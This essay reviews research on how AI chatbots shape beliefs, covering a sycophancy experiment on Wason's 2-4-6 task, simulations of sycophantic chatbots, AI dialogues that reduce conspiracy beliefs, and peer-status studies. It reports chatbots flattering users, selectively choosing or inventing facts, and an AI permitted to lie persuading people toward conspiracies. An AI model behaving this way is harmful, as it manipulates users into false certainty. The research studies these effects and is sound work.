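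An average can stay stable while certainty grows, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the true rule is "three even numbers", and 100 users consider only that rule and a narrower one, "even numbers going up by two", to which they give a probability of 70%. Suppose also that one in ten even triples goes up by two.

Seventy users state the narrow rule, and the chatbot shows them triples like 8-10-12, which raises their confidence in it to 96%. The other thirty state the true rule and see random even triples. Three of these users happen to see one that goes up by two and also become 96% sure of the narrow rule, while the other 27 see one that rules it out. Average belief in the narrow rule is still 70%, but 73 people are now almost certain of a false rule. An unbiased chatbot would have shown all 100 users random even triples, and about 90 would have rejected the narrow rule immediately.

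A source can be useful even if the user's average confidence stays the same. In the earlier worked example, the user's confidence also averages 60% across objections and agreements, but it falls mostly when she is wrong and rises mostly when she is right. With the sycophantic chatbot, whether confidence rises or falls depends instead on what the user said.

The result also assumes that people state each rule with a probability equal to their belief in it. If all 100 users had stated the rule they thought more likely, the chatbot would have shown them all a triple going up by two, and average belief in the false rule would have risen to 96%. Sycophantic examples could therefore mislead people who always state the rule they think more likely.

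### The experiment with GPT-5.1

Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people with a modified version of Wason's 2-4-6 task. The hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even. GPT-5.1 supplied the new triples, whereas Wason's students had proposed their own. Everyone started with 2-4-6, stated a rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct, and then received another triple. There were three rounds, so participants saw only two new triples before giving their final answer. The AI's instructions differed between five groups of participants.

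| Group | How the AI chose its triples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even triples, whatever the participant guessed | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To contradict the participant's guess while fitting the true rule | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction about triples, but an instruction to validate the participant enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit both the participant's guess and the true rule | 8.4% |
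| Default | No instruction about how to choose triples | 5.9% |

The confidence results support the theory. Between the first and third rounds, average confidence rose 9.5 points in the confirming group and 5.4 points in the default group, but fell 20.6 points in the disconfirming group and 56.8 points in the random group. People using the default chatbot became more confident even though about 94% of them finished with the wrong rule. The difference also appeared among people who never found the rule, whose confidence rose 10.5 points with confirming examples and fell 15.8 points with disconfirming ones.

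Contradictory examples clearly made people less sure, but the experiment does not show that they helped people find the answer. The most direct comparison of agreement with contradiction is between the confirming and disconfirming groups, whose discovery rates differed by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = .143). The disconfirming group's discovery rate was significantly higher than the default group's only on a one-sided test (p = .043). The evidence for the 23.6-point gap between the random and default groups is much stronger, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13 to 34 points, although this comparison was exploratory.

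Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the default chatbot behaved like the confirming one. For discovery rates, this conclusion rests on a test that counted two groups as equivalent if they differed by less than 11.9 percentage points. That margin is twice the default group's discovery rate, and it is also wider than the 8.2-point gap between the default and disconfirming groups. The agreeable chatbot was the one instructed to flatter people, yet its users found the rule twice as often as those with the default chatbot. With rates this low, the difference may be chance, but it is a reason to distinguish a flattering tone from a biased choice of examples.

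More participants left early in the random group, where 16.1% of final confidence ratings were missing, than in the confirming group, where 1.8% were. If people left because the random triples confused them, those who stayed may have been better at the puzzle or more patient. This difference in dropout probably doesn't explain the main result. Even if 16% of the random group gave no final rule and all of them would have failed, the group's discovery rate would still be about 25%, roughly four times the default group's. The confidence figures are harder to correct because nobody knows how confident the missing participants were.

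### Why random examples did better than contradictory ones

Batista and Griffiths say the random group succeeded because its triples fitted the rule but violated people's expectations. The disconfirming group's triples also did both, so this explanation is incomplete.

One likely reason is that a triple chosen to contradict a guess can still closely resemble triples that fit it. For a participant who guesses "increases by two", the AI might show 2-8-14, which refutes the guess but fits "even numbers with equal gaps". If the participant adopts that rule, the next triple might be 2-4-10, which refutes it but fits "increasing even numbers". After both triples, the participant still has the wrong rule. A random triple such as 48-6-20 rules out all three guesses at once.

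Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019), in *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, work through a similar case with animals. Suppose a helpful teacher picks two animals, a dog and a wolf, from a list of those that produce a certain chemical. This pair is about 20,000 times more likely if the list contains only the 36 species of canine than if it contains all 5,000 species of mammal, so a learner should strongly favour the canine list. If the teacher picks a dog and a koala instead, the mammal list is the only one considered that fits.

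People reason in roughly this way. In an experiment by Hayes and colleagues, the 184 participants were more willing to generalise from varied examples than from similar ones, especially when they believed that someone had chosen the examples to be helpful. Chatbot users have good reason to believe this. If a user asks a chatbot to illustrate a rule and it shows 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24, she can sensibly infer a narrow rule unless she knows that it chose those examples based on her own guess.

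The disconfirming instructions also became impossible to follow once a participant correctly guessed "even numbers", because no triple could both contradict that guess and fit the true rule. Whatever the AI showed next might have led some people to abandon the right answer. Even when all its examples are true, an AI told to contradict every guess has the same weakness as any contrarian AI, which is that it objects to right guesses as well as wrong ones.

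The Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026) describes a model of scientists choosing experiments, by Marina Dubova, Arseny Moskvichev and Kevin Zollman. The simulated scientists developed better theories when they chose experiments at random than when they chose them to confirm a theory, refute it or settle a disagreement between two theories. Experiments chosen with a theory in mind produced narrower data, and the simulated scientists rated their theories highly even when the theories were wrong.

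Contradiction can still help when the reasoner has time to use it. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) had 12 language models play a version of Wason's task with categories of words instead of numbers. The models chose their own tests and had up to 20 turns. Those that more often tried examples outside their current guess found the hidden category much more often. The models could keep testing after each refutation, whereas the people in the GPT-5.1 experiment had to answer after two new triples.

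The random condition would also be hard to reproduce in ordinary use. Its triples were drawn at random from even numbers only, so whoever wrote the list already knew the answer. A chatbot discussing whether a diet works has no such list, but it can search for evidence using terms that do not depend on the user's opinion and report what it finds on both sides.

### Selected truths and warned users

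In the confirming condition, the AI was supposed to show only triples that fitted the hidden rule, so it could mislead people without giving any false examples. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) examine the effect of this over a long conversation, using simulated users who update perfectly by Bayes' rule but start out believing that the chatbot is impartial.

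In each of 100 rounds, the simulated user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and the chatbot reports a fact. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the true answer. If she trusts the chatbot, she therefore multiplies the odds of whichever answer the fact supports by 1.5. If she starts at 50%, she becomes over 99% sure once one answer has twelve more facts supporting it than the other. In some rounds, the chatbot reports whatever best supports her opinion, inventing it if necessary.

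When the chatbot flattered the user in every round, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the false answer. Even a chatbot that flattered the user in one round out of ten produced more of these cases than an impartial one. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention.

Warning simulated users also helped. These users knew how a sycophantic chatbot selects its replies and estimated from the conversation how often it was doing so. They were misled much less often than unwarned users, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still misled more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the sycophancy became easier to detect. A chatbot that could report only true facts misled warned users more often than one that could invent facts. Chandra and colleagues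 suspect this is because selected truths leave fewer signs of bias.

The same model suggests that a contrarian chatbot poses a different danger. If it always reported evidence against the user's latest opinion, a user who trusted it would drift back towards 50% confidence each time she began to lean one way. She would be as unlikely to become sure of the truth as of a falsehood.

### From one short task to chatbots in general

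The simulations concern ideal reasoners, and the GPT-5.1 experiment used one abstract puzzle with nothing at stake. The experiment did not test how participants later performed without help. It also had no group that worked without an AI, so it cannot show whether using a chatbot is worse than not using one. Participants had almost no other evidence, because they could not propose a triple, look anything up or ask the AI for a counterexample.

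A much broader experiment, reported in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), found a different overall effect. It gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then either chatted with an AI or decided without one. The AI was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it moved people away from their initial leaning by an average of 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the opposite.

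A version of the AI instructed to be more sycophantic changed people's views less than the ordinary version did, though it didn't push them further in the direction they were already leaning than having no chat at all. Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary version supplied enough useful information to outweigh its bias. On tasks with correct answers, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, while confidence rose by a similar amount.

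The two experiments are compatible. Batista and Griffiths's equation describes a chatbot whose examples all depend on the user's guess. An ordinary chatbot favours the user's side but also mentions facts and objections she hadn't considered, which can improve her answer. The puzzle isolates one way agreement can mislead, and the results on confidence are good evidence that it affects real people. Its importance in a given conversation depends on what else the chatbot tells the user, so it can't be determined from one puzzle with two new examples.

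## How AI counterargument changes beliefs, and for how long

Conspiracy theories are a hard test for counterargument because many people who believe one have already heard others dispute it. Psychologists have often attributed the persistence of these beliefs to needs such as control, certainty or belonging, which evidence does not meet. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) proposed in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that believers rarely encounter evidence that addresses their own reasons for believing. One person may doubt the moon landings because the flag seemed to wave, and another because no stars appear in the photographs. A general rebuttal might address neither reason, but a chatbot can respond to the one a person gives.

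### From a stated belief to a second rating

The experiments followed these steps:

1. The participant describes a conspiracy theory they find credible and, on the next page, the evidence or events that led them to believe it.
2. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condenses both answers into one sentence. The participant rates that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis includes only people who answer 50 or more.
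3. A random draw assigns 60% of participants to a conversation about their theory and 40% to one about something unrelated, such as firefighters or whether they prefer cats or dogs.
4. For the conversation about the theory, the AI receives the participant's reasons and rating, with instructions to persuade them that the theory is unsupported. The two exchange three rounds of messages, which takes 8.4 minutes on average.
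5. The participant rates the same sentence again.

Participants knew they were talking to an AI. In two experiments, belief fell further after a conversation about the theory than after an unrelated one, by 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 in the second. In the first experiment, belief ended below 50 points for 27.4% of the people who had discussed their theory, compared with 2.4% of the others.

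The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment after ten days and again after two months, and found no significant return to the old belief. About 14% did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had gone back to their original rating, the difference would still have been 12.7 points. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

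These figures come from the original article, to which *Science* later attached an expression of concern. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that a code-merging error added extra rows to the public dataset, and that the analysis did not apply the screening criteria as the article described. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, in which 2,044 believers had complete ratings, compared with the 2,190 participants reported in the article. The reduction is still about 20% of the original belief and still lasts two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

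Others have extended the method. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports a lasting reduction in those beliefs. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) describes using the method on theories that are still emerging.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

The 2024 result does not show why the conversations work. The evidence might persuade people, but they might also defer to a machine that seems impartial, or become less defensive because the exchange is patient and friendly. They might also change their minds because the procedure has them write out their reasons, which can reveal gaps.

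Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations in *Just the Facts*, in two experiments with 2,193 people in total. The first used GPT-4 and changed one feature at a time. The second used GPT-5.2 and compared the standard conversation to a single tailored message and to a conversation about an unrelated topic.

| Experiment | Version | Average fall in belief, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
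| First | Standard conversation (baseline) | 10.9 |
| First | The AI informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| First | The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| First | The instructions call the conversation a debate | 11.9 |
| First | The instructions disclose that the AI will try to change the participant's mind | 9.1 |
| First | The rated sentence leaves out the participant's evidence | 13.3 |
| First | The participant rates the belief before giving evidence | 10.3 |
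| First | The AI persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second | Standard conversation (baseline) | 14.6 |
| Second | Single tailored message | 11.8 |
| Second | Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Only the version without facts clearly weakened the effect. The AI in that version still had to make clear that the theory was false, but its instructions ruled out evidence, alternative explanations and reasoning, so it relied on analogies, stories and feelings. In 91% of its first messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. These conversations averaged fewer than one specific factual claim, compared with about 13 in the other groups. A typical claim was that a horizontal rod along the top edge of the Apollo flag held it out.

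Disagreement without evidence, even with emotional appeals added, changed beliefs only about a third as much as disagreement with evidence. Similarly, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, found that among 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud, conversations tailored to their claims reduced their confidence more than a simple statement that the claim was incorrect.

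The no-facts instruction removed several things at once, including sources and logical argument, so the experiment cannot show which matters most. Costello and colleagues also had a language model rate the persuasive strategies in the AI's first messages. Belief fell further when the AI rebutted a person's specific claims and cited sources or experts. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy were not associated with larger drops. These results are correlational, but they agree with what participants wrote, since those who had changed their rating mostly credited facts and logic.

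The other comparisons in the first experiment are less precise than the table may suggest. Each could reliably detect only a difference of about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the baseline effect. Warmth, length or apparent neutrality might each contribute a few points that these comparisons would miss. Still, the researchers' statistical model gives a probability of at least 97% that every version with facts kept at least half of the effect, so none of those features seems essential.

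The single message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. In the larger Chilean classroom study, by contrast, only the counterarguments that pupils produced themselves were associated with larger gains. The results may differ because the people who read the single message had already done some work of their own by writing out their theory and their evidence for it. Lowering a rating may also take less work than learning how forces work.

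Most participants remained believers. In the second experiment, average belief after the standard conversation was still 65.9, and 23.1% of those who started above 50 ended below 50.

### Trust in AI

Trust in AI seems to make people more likely to change their minds, but it accounts for only part of the change. Costello and colleagues pooled 2,594 people from three experiments, all of whom had rated their trust in technologies like ChatGPT beforehand on a seven-point scale. Each additional point of trust was associated with an effect about 2.1 points larger. But people one standard deviation below average in trust still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than similar people in the control groups. This suggests that people weren't simply deferring to the AI, since those who distrust it would then have hardly changed their minds.

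A separate experiment cited in the same paper found comparable reductions when participants believed they were talking to a human expert, so special deference to machines is unlikely to explain the effect. Deference to authority still might, since an expert also appears to know more than the participant.

Openness to evidence may also matter. In the first 2024 experiment, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about revising their beliefs changed their minds more. But they answered it about 12 days after the conversation, so some may have described themselves as open-minded because they had recently changed their minds.

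### A debate label is not an attack on competence

Belief fell by 11.9 points when the instructions called the conversation a debate and by 10.9 points when they did not, so the label did not seem to reduce the effect. It might have been expected to, because research on peers suggests that an argument becomes less useful when people feel it is about who is more competent.

The two findings are compatible because the manipulations were different. In the debate condition, participants read two extra sentences saying that they would debate the AI and that each side would try to persuade the other. The AI's instructions were the same as in the baseline condition, and participants still read that it was "neutral and non-judgmental". In the experiment by Darnon, Doll and Butera, the partner's messages attacked participants' ability, which nothing in the debate condition did.

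The studies also measured different outcomes. Darnon and colleagues tested students on the text they had studied, while the conspiracy experiments asked people to rate one sentence again. A participant can lower that rating after examining both sides (epistemic regulation), or because the AI obviously knows more and arguing is tiring. Researchers can't tell from the rating which of these happened, or whether the debate label made some people more intent on winning (competitive regulation). The comparison was also imprecise, and is consistent with the debate label weakening the effect by about 3.6 points or strengthening it by about 4.9.

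In a direct test, all participants would receive the same tailored facts, half would also receive remarks such as "you haven't understood this," and all would later assess new claims alone.

### When the AI is wrong or no answer is right

If AI persuades people mostly with factual claims, it matters a lot whether those claims are true, and users often cannot check. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it and was allowed to lie.

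The AI changed average belief substantially whether it argued for or against the conspiracy, and the true side had no consistent advantage. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard the case against it. Trust is a poor guide to accuracy in other settings too. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people trust a chatbot more when it is more conversational, even if its information is wrong.

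Some of the results do favour the truth. Arguments against the conspiracy produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction reversed the effect of arguments for it. When the researchers instructed the AI to provide only accurate information, its arguments for the conspiracy became far less persuasive. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for the conspiracy. The participants started out unsure, so people with firm and correct views might be harder to mislead. Even so, the experiments show that a large change of mind is not evidence that the AI was right. A judge who hears a single AI argue for one answer faces the same problem.

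*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared how AI responses affect beliefs about factual claims and about opinions. Each of the 304 participants judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions using a slider that could not be left at the midpoint. They then read an AI's response and set the slider again.

Participants switched to the AI's opposing stance in 21.0% of all responses. This figure understates the effect of disagreement because the total includes trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. The AI disagreed in about 43% of trials, and participants switched in roughly half of those.

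The AI was always right on the factual claims, and participants' accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. On the opinions, the researchers had it support the participant half the time and oppose them the other half. Its stance was therefore no evidence of which view was better, yet participants' agreement with it rose from 50.0% to 65.2%. Its reasons may have been good, but there might have been equally good reasons for the other side.

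Participants also switched more often after detailed responses, with several facts, statistics and sources, than after brief ones. A plain tone produced more switching than a hesitant one ("I'm not sure"), but an emphatic tone ("undoubtedly") did not produce more than a hesitant one. In almost 10% of trials, participants misread which side the AI was on, and this often explained why they moved away from its stance.

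People with stronger initial views switched less often, unlike in the age-guessing experiment by Kovach and colleagues. Participants in that experiment were judging strangers' faces, so they may have had little basis for their confidence.

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) gave moral dilemmas, which have no correct answer, to 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83. In one dilemma, pulling a switch diverts a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Participants rated how appropriate each act was on a six-point scale. They then watched a recording of ChatGPT producing an argument against their answer, read the argument aloud and rated the act again.

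The researchers prepared arguments for both sides so that the AI would disagree with every participant. On the switch dilemma, 32.3% of participants reversed their judgement, and on the footbridge dilemma, 36.9% did.

| Group | Reversed on the switch dilemma | Reversed on the footbridge dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 23.2% | 32.1% |
| Older adults | 39.2% | 40.5% |

The age difference in reversals could be due to chance (p = .08), although older adults moved significantly further along the scale on the switch dilemma. Only 12% of older adults had used a language model, compared with 84% of the younger group, so unfamiliarity might explain some of the difference. On the footbridge dilemma, older adults with lower scores on cognitive tests were more likely to reverse. On both dilemmas, people who had found the dilemma difficult were more likely to change their minds.

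Trust in AI did not predict reversals. This result is consistent with the conspiracy experiments, because the association they found among 2,594 people was modest and could easily be missed in a sample of 130.

Some of the reversals may have had little to do with the argument. The study had no control group that answered twice without seeing a counterargument, and a move from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted as a reversal. The experimenter also reminded participants of their first answer just before showing them the case against it, which some may have taken as a hint. The AI would have opposed either answer, so a reversal does not indicate better judgement.

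### Warnings about persuasion

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested whether a short warning makes AI less persuasive. They had 3,208 Americans each talk with an AI that was trying to change their view on a political topic, such as whether to allow denser housing. Some first read a warning that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively.

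The warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). People without a warning moved by 8.4 points on average, so the reduction was only a few points. General trust in AI did not fall significantly. Telling people which side the AI would take as well as giving the general warning made no detectable difference.

In the conspiracy experiment, by contrast, people who knew that the AI would try to change their minds lowered their belief almost as much as everyone else (9.1 points against 10.9). This may be because they had learned only the AI's aim, while the political warning also said that the information might be one-sided, which is a reason to discount the facts themselves. Political questions also usually have reasonable arguments on both sides, so people can more easily discount what they hear. The contrast could also be partly due to chance, because a 48%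 reduction would have lowered the conspiracy effect by about 5 points, too small a difference for that experiment to detect reliably.

A warning is most useful if it helps people tell sound arguments from misleading ones. If it makes them discount both equally, it will protect them from manipulation but also make them less likely to accept good corrections. Orchinik and Rand leave to future research whether warnings make people more discerning and whether they work for factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories.

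### Which outcomes the studies measure

These studies mainly measure accuracy, rather than calibration, durability or unaided performance, and only on the claim under discussion. Wu and colleagues could score accuracy directly on factual claims. In the conspiracy experiments, a lower belief rating counts as more accurate when the theory is false. In 1.2% of the 2024 cases, the theory was true, such as MK Ultra, a real CIA programme. Belief did not fall significantly in those cases, even though the AI was instructed to argue against the theories, but there were too few cases to support a conclusion. Accuracy has no agreed meaning for the opinions and moral dilemmas.

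The evidence on how long belief changes last comes from the first 2024 experiment and its two-month follow-up. In the 2026 experiments, participants gave their second rating immediately after the conversation, so these experiments cannot show whether a single message or a debate has equally lasting effects.

Calibration is hard to judge from a single belief. Someone whose confidence in a false theory falls from 80% to 66% has moved in the right direction, but may be no better calibrated on other claims. In the study by Wu and colleagues, both accuracy and certainty rose on the factual claims, but this doesn't show whether certainty matched accuracy any better than before.

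The effect on theories that the AI never mentioned comes closest to measuring unaided performance. In the first 2024 experiment, average belief in 15 common conspiracy theories fell by 3.05 points among people who had discussed their own theory with the AI, and rose by 1.64 points in the control group. Two months later, the first group's average was still 2.46 points below its starting level. Costello and colleagues take this as a sign that participants had seriously considered the arguments.

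Participants may have learned to ask better questions about any conspiracy theory, or they may just have become more doubtful of such theories in general. Either change would lower average belief in the 15 theories, because all of them were false. A delayed test like the one Trattner describes could distinguish between the two explanations if it included both true and false claims.

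## Whether the AI's higher standing cancels the benefit

When two classmates disagree about what a half plus a third equals, neither has much reason to adopt the other's answer, so they have to examine the fractions. A student who thinks her partner is far better at mathematics may give in or become defensive, and learn little about fractions.

Disagreements between users and chatbots can involve status asymmetry, a difference in perceived competence or authority, because many users think a chatbot knows more than they do about most subjects. If disagreement teaches people only when neither side can simply defer to the other, a chatbot could correct users' answers without improving their reasoning.

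The worry goes back to Piaget, who contrasted children's relations with adults and with each other in *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932). Children look up to adults and tend to accept their rules without understanding the reasons for them. Among equals, nobody can settle a question by authority, so children have to give reasons and follow each other's reasoning. Piaget drew mainly on conversations with children about marbles and fairness, but later researchers also studied problem solving. Sommet, Darnon and Butera, in *To Confirm or to Conform* (2015), review early experiments in which children facing a disagreeing adult, a parent or a more advanced peer imitated that person's answer only superficially and briefly. They also cite exceptions in which boys who disagreed with more competent girls tended to keep their own answers, and fourth-year university students resisted a teacher-researcher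 whom they found threatening.

### Copying an answer and taking it in

An experiment by Maggi, Butera and Mugny (1996) separated copying from a deeper change. *Social influence dynamics in aptitude tasks* (Quiamzade and Mugny, 2001) describes the procedure. Volunteers in Geneva estimated the lengths of lines, supposedly as a test of ability, and received a made-up score of 24 (mediocre) or 78 (excellent) out of 100. They then estimated 12 more lines, which averaged 20 cm, after learning that another person, who also had a score of 24 or 78, put the average at 9 cm.

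Finally, participants drew a line that they thought was 8 cm long. Anyone who had come to believe that these lines measured only 9 cm would now think of a centimetre as longer and draw a longer line. The averages come from Mugny, Butera and Falomir, in *Social Influence and Threat in Social Comparison between Self and Source’s Competence*.

| Participant's score | Other person's score | Estimate of the 20 cm lines | Length of the "8 cm" drawing |
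|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 21.92 cm | 7.90 cm |
| 24 | 78 | 17.70 cm | 6.72 cm |
| 78 | 24 | 25.42 cm | 6.91 cm |
| 78 | 78 | 21.59 cm | 7.31 cm |
| None | No other person | 24.96 cm | 6.76 cm |

Only two of these averages differed significantly from the control group in the last row. Low scorers moved their estimates towards those of a high scorer, but then drew the same line as the control group. With another low scorer, they changed their estimates less and their drawings more.

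Mugny and colleagues call this second case a conflict of incompetencies. The participant can't trust the other person's answer, but rejecting it doesn't make her own answer right, so she has to think about the task. The claim she absorbs may still be false, as it was here. It happened to improve the drawings because the control group underestimated the length of a centimetre.

### Testing a guess against a novice or an expert

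The same researchers adapted Wason's 2-4-6 task to see how a partner's standing affects the way people test their guesses. In the early versions, participants saw a rule and a test of it that had supposedly been proposed by either most previous participants or only a few. Legrenzi, Butera and colleagues (1991), in *Majority and minority influence in inductive reasoning*, found that among 93 students a majority produced convergent thinking and a minority more divergent thinking. Legrenzi, Mugny and colleagues, in *Majority and minority influence, task representation and inductive reasoning*, also told some of their 155 participants that the problems had a single correct answer and others that several answers were possible. People adopted the majority's rule most often when they believed there was one answer. They tested the most number triples that didn't fit their own guess when a minority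 had proposed the rule and they believed there were several answers.

In a later experiment described by Mugny and colleagues, each participant was committed to one rule, faced an expert or a novice who defended another, and tested one of the two. People facing the expert mostly looked for support for their own rule and tried to refute the expert's, while people facing the novice tested both rules in the same way. When everyone then solved a further problem alone, most of those who had faced the expert went back to looking for support, while those who had faced the novice kept trying to refute their guesses.

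This shows what people did after the disagreement, so it is better evidence about their reasoning than an answer given during it. It also suggests that simple trust cannot explain the expert's effect, since participants were trying to prove the expert wrong.

*Interaction with a high- versus low-competence influence source in inductive reasoning*, by Butera, Caverni and Rossi, reports that people who worked with an actual partner learned to look for evidence against their guess when the partner seemed less competent. When the partner seemed highly competent, they looked for confirmation, even if the partner was demonstrating the better method. In the second study, however, participants often looked for evidence against their guess when the partner broke a norm of conversation, regardless of the partner's competence.

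All these experiments measure how people test their guesses, not how often they find the rule. Klayman and Ha showed that testing cases that don't fit a guess does not always help. The later problem was also of the same kind and in the same experiment, so nobody knows whether the habit lasted until the next day.

### When a competent partner can teach

An expert's competence might reduce the benefit of disagreement because it makes people feel incompetent. If so, removing that feeling should restore the benefit. Butera, Mugny and Tomei tested part of this in 2000 by telling high-school students that they were highly competent at the number task and that another student was equally good. Half had to divide 100 points of competence between themselves and the other student, so any points they gave away reduced their own score. The rest could give up to 100 points to each. Half of each group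 also saw the pyramid demonstration, which Darnon, Doll and Butera later used to show students that two conflicting views can both be right. The table gives the rate at which students tested against a guess, as Mugny and colleagues report it.

| | Divided 100 points | Up to 100 points each |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 6% | 33% |
| Pyramid demonstration | 38% | 64% |

The rate differed tenfold between conditions, even though the other student was equally competent in all of them. The experiment therefore shows that rivalry matters, but because these students were comparing themselves with an equal, it doesn't show what happens with a more competent partner. Rivalry can also make disagreement with a novice less useful. In *Conflict between incompetences and influence of a low-expertise source in hypothesis-testing*, Butera and Mugny (1995) had 69 people compare their competence with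 a novice's, and dividing the points led them to assert themselves against the novice.

*The coordination of problem solving strategies* (Quiamzade, Mugny and Darnon, 2009) varied the partner's competence. Participants solved anagrams after seeing someone else's strategy, and could keep their own method, copy the other one or combine the two. They combined the methods more often when the other person seemed less competent, but only if that person's strategy was useful. In a second experiment, half of the participants first went through a procedure that led them to consider other viewpoints. Among them, the difference disappeared because the competent person's influence rose. The disadvantage of high competence therefore seems to depend on how people approach the exchange.

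Students can also change a settled belief because an expert contradicts it. In one study, most of the French-speaking psychology students thought that an ideal group of friends has no leader. Researchers showed them invented scientific findings that either supported or contradicted this belief. Afterwards, 52% of the students who saw contradicting findings said a group with a leader could be ideal, compared with 24% of those who saw supporting findings.

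In a follow-up, the contradicting findings came from a student whose dissertation had either earned top marks or failed. Participants again compared their competence with the student's in one of the two ways. The student with top marks produced more favourable attitudes to leadership, whichever comparison participants made. With that student, participants' idea of what makes a group ideal changed more when they could acknowledge the student's competence without lowering their own (3.81 against 3.00 on a six-point scale). With the student who had failed, the form of comparison made no significant difference.

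From such results, Mugny and colleagues distinguish two ways of following a superior. Under "informational constraint", people feel inferior, adopt the answer and stop thinking. Under "informational dependence", they treat the superior as a source of knowledge and can apply what they learn elsewhere. Quiamzade and Mugny suggest that a recognised teaching role helps, because learners then accept the difference in competence and can focus on the content. A user might also see a chatbot as a teacher. However, the friendship studies show only that students accepted an invented claim.

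A better-informed partner has a clear advantage when a problem needs knowledge that learners lack. In a study by Trouche and colleagues, ten-year-olds did better on new problems after an adult's explanation than after a discussion with peers, because many peer groups never found the right answer. The adult explained and did not object, so the study did not test disagreement, but its result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that only equals can teach.

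### Who defends and who yields

Sommet and colleagues asked why some people resist a more competent partner and others give in. They divided the wish to perform well into the goal of outperforming others and the goal of not doing worse than others.

In the first study, 139 Swiss university students read about memory for word lists. Half read that people best remember the first words on a list, and the other half read that they best remember the last. A fictitious partner, either a fellow bachelor's student or a PhD student, then replied with the opposite view. Both effects are real, so a student could have reconciled the two answers.

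With the PhD student, participants who most wanted to outperform others reported defending their own answer more (β = .49), and those who most wanted to avoid doing badly reported yielding more (β = .38). β measures the strength of the relation, and zero means none. With a fellow bachelor's student, neither relation was distinguishable from zero (.09 and −.12).

The goals in that study were the students' own, so some other trait might explain the result. The second study therefore assigned goals to 70 vocational students. When the partner was from a higher grade, those told to outperform others preferred their own answer to the partner's more strongly than those told to avoid doing worse. When the partner was from the same grade, the goals made no significant difference.

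The third study is the most directly relevant to chatbots. In it, 289 students took a fake knowledge test and then disagreed with a partner about the causes of bipolar disorder. Some were told that both had scored 65, others were told that the partner had scored 80, and the rest saw no scores. Students who saw no scores responded much as if the partner were superior. In fact, wanting to outperform others predicted defensiveness more clearly with a partner of unknown competence (β = .39) than with a superior one (β = .11, which could be due to chance). Chatbots don't show a score either, so users who are unsure how good a chatbot is might react the same way.

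In the last study, 77 students discussed the causes of Alzheimer's disease face to face, and judges watched the videos and counted the remarks students made without giving reasons. With a higher-scoring partner, students who feared doing badly more often agreed without giving reasons. The evidence for defensiveness was weaker (p = .06), and both behaviours were rare, at less than one instance per student. None of the four studies tested what students learned.

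### The same words from a person and from an AI

An AI might be less threatening than a competent person, because losing an argument to a machine doesn't hurt anyone's reputation. It might instead be more threatening, or users might not think of it as a rival at all. Experiments can distinguish these possibilities by giving people the same AI conversation and varying only whether they think their partner is an AI or a person.

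In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 participants each talked with GPT-4o, which argued against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. Some were told they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two groups. In the expert group, 45% later described their partner in words that clearly implied a human, while 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

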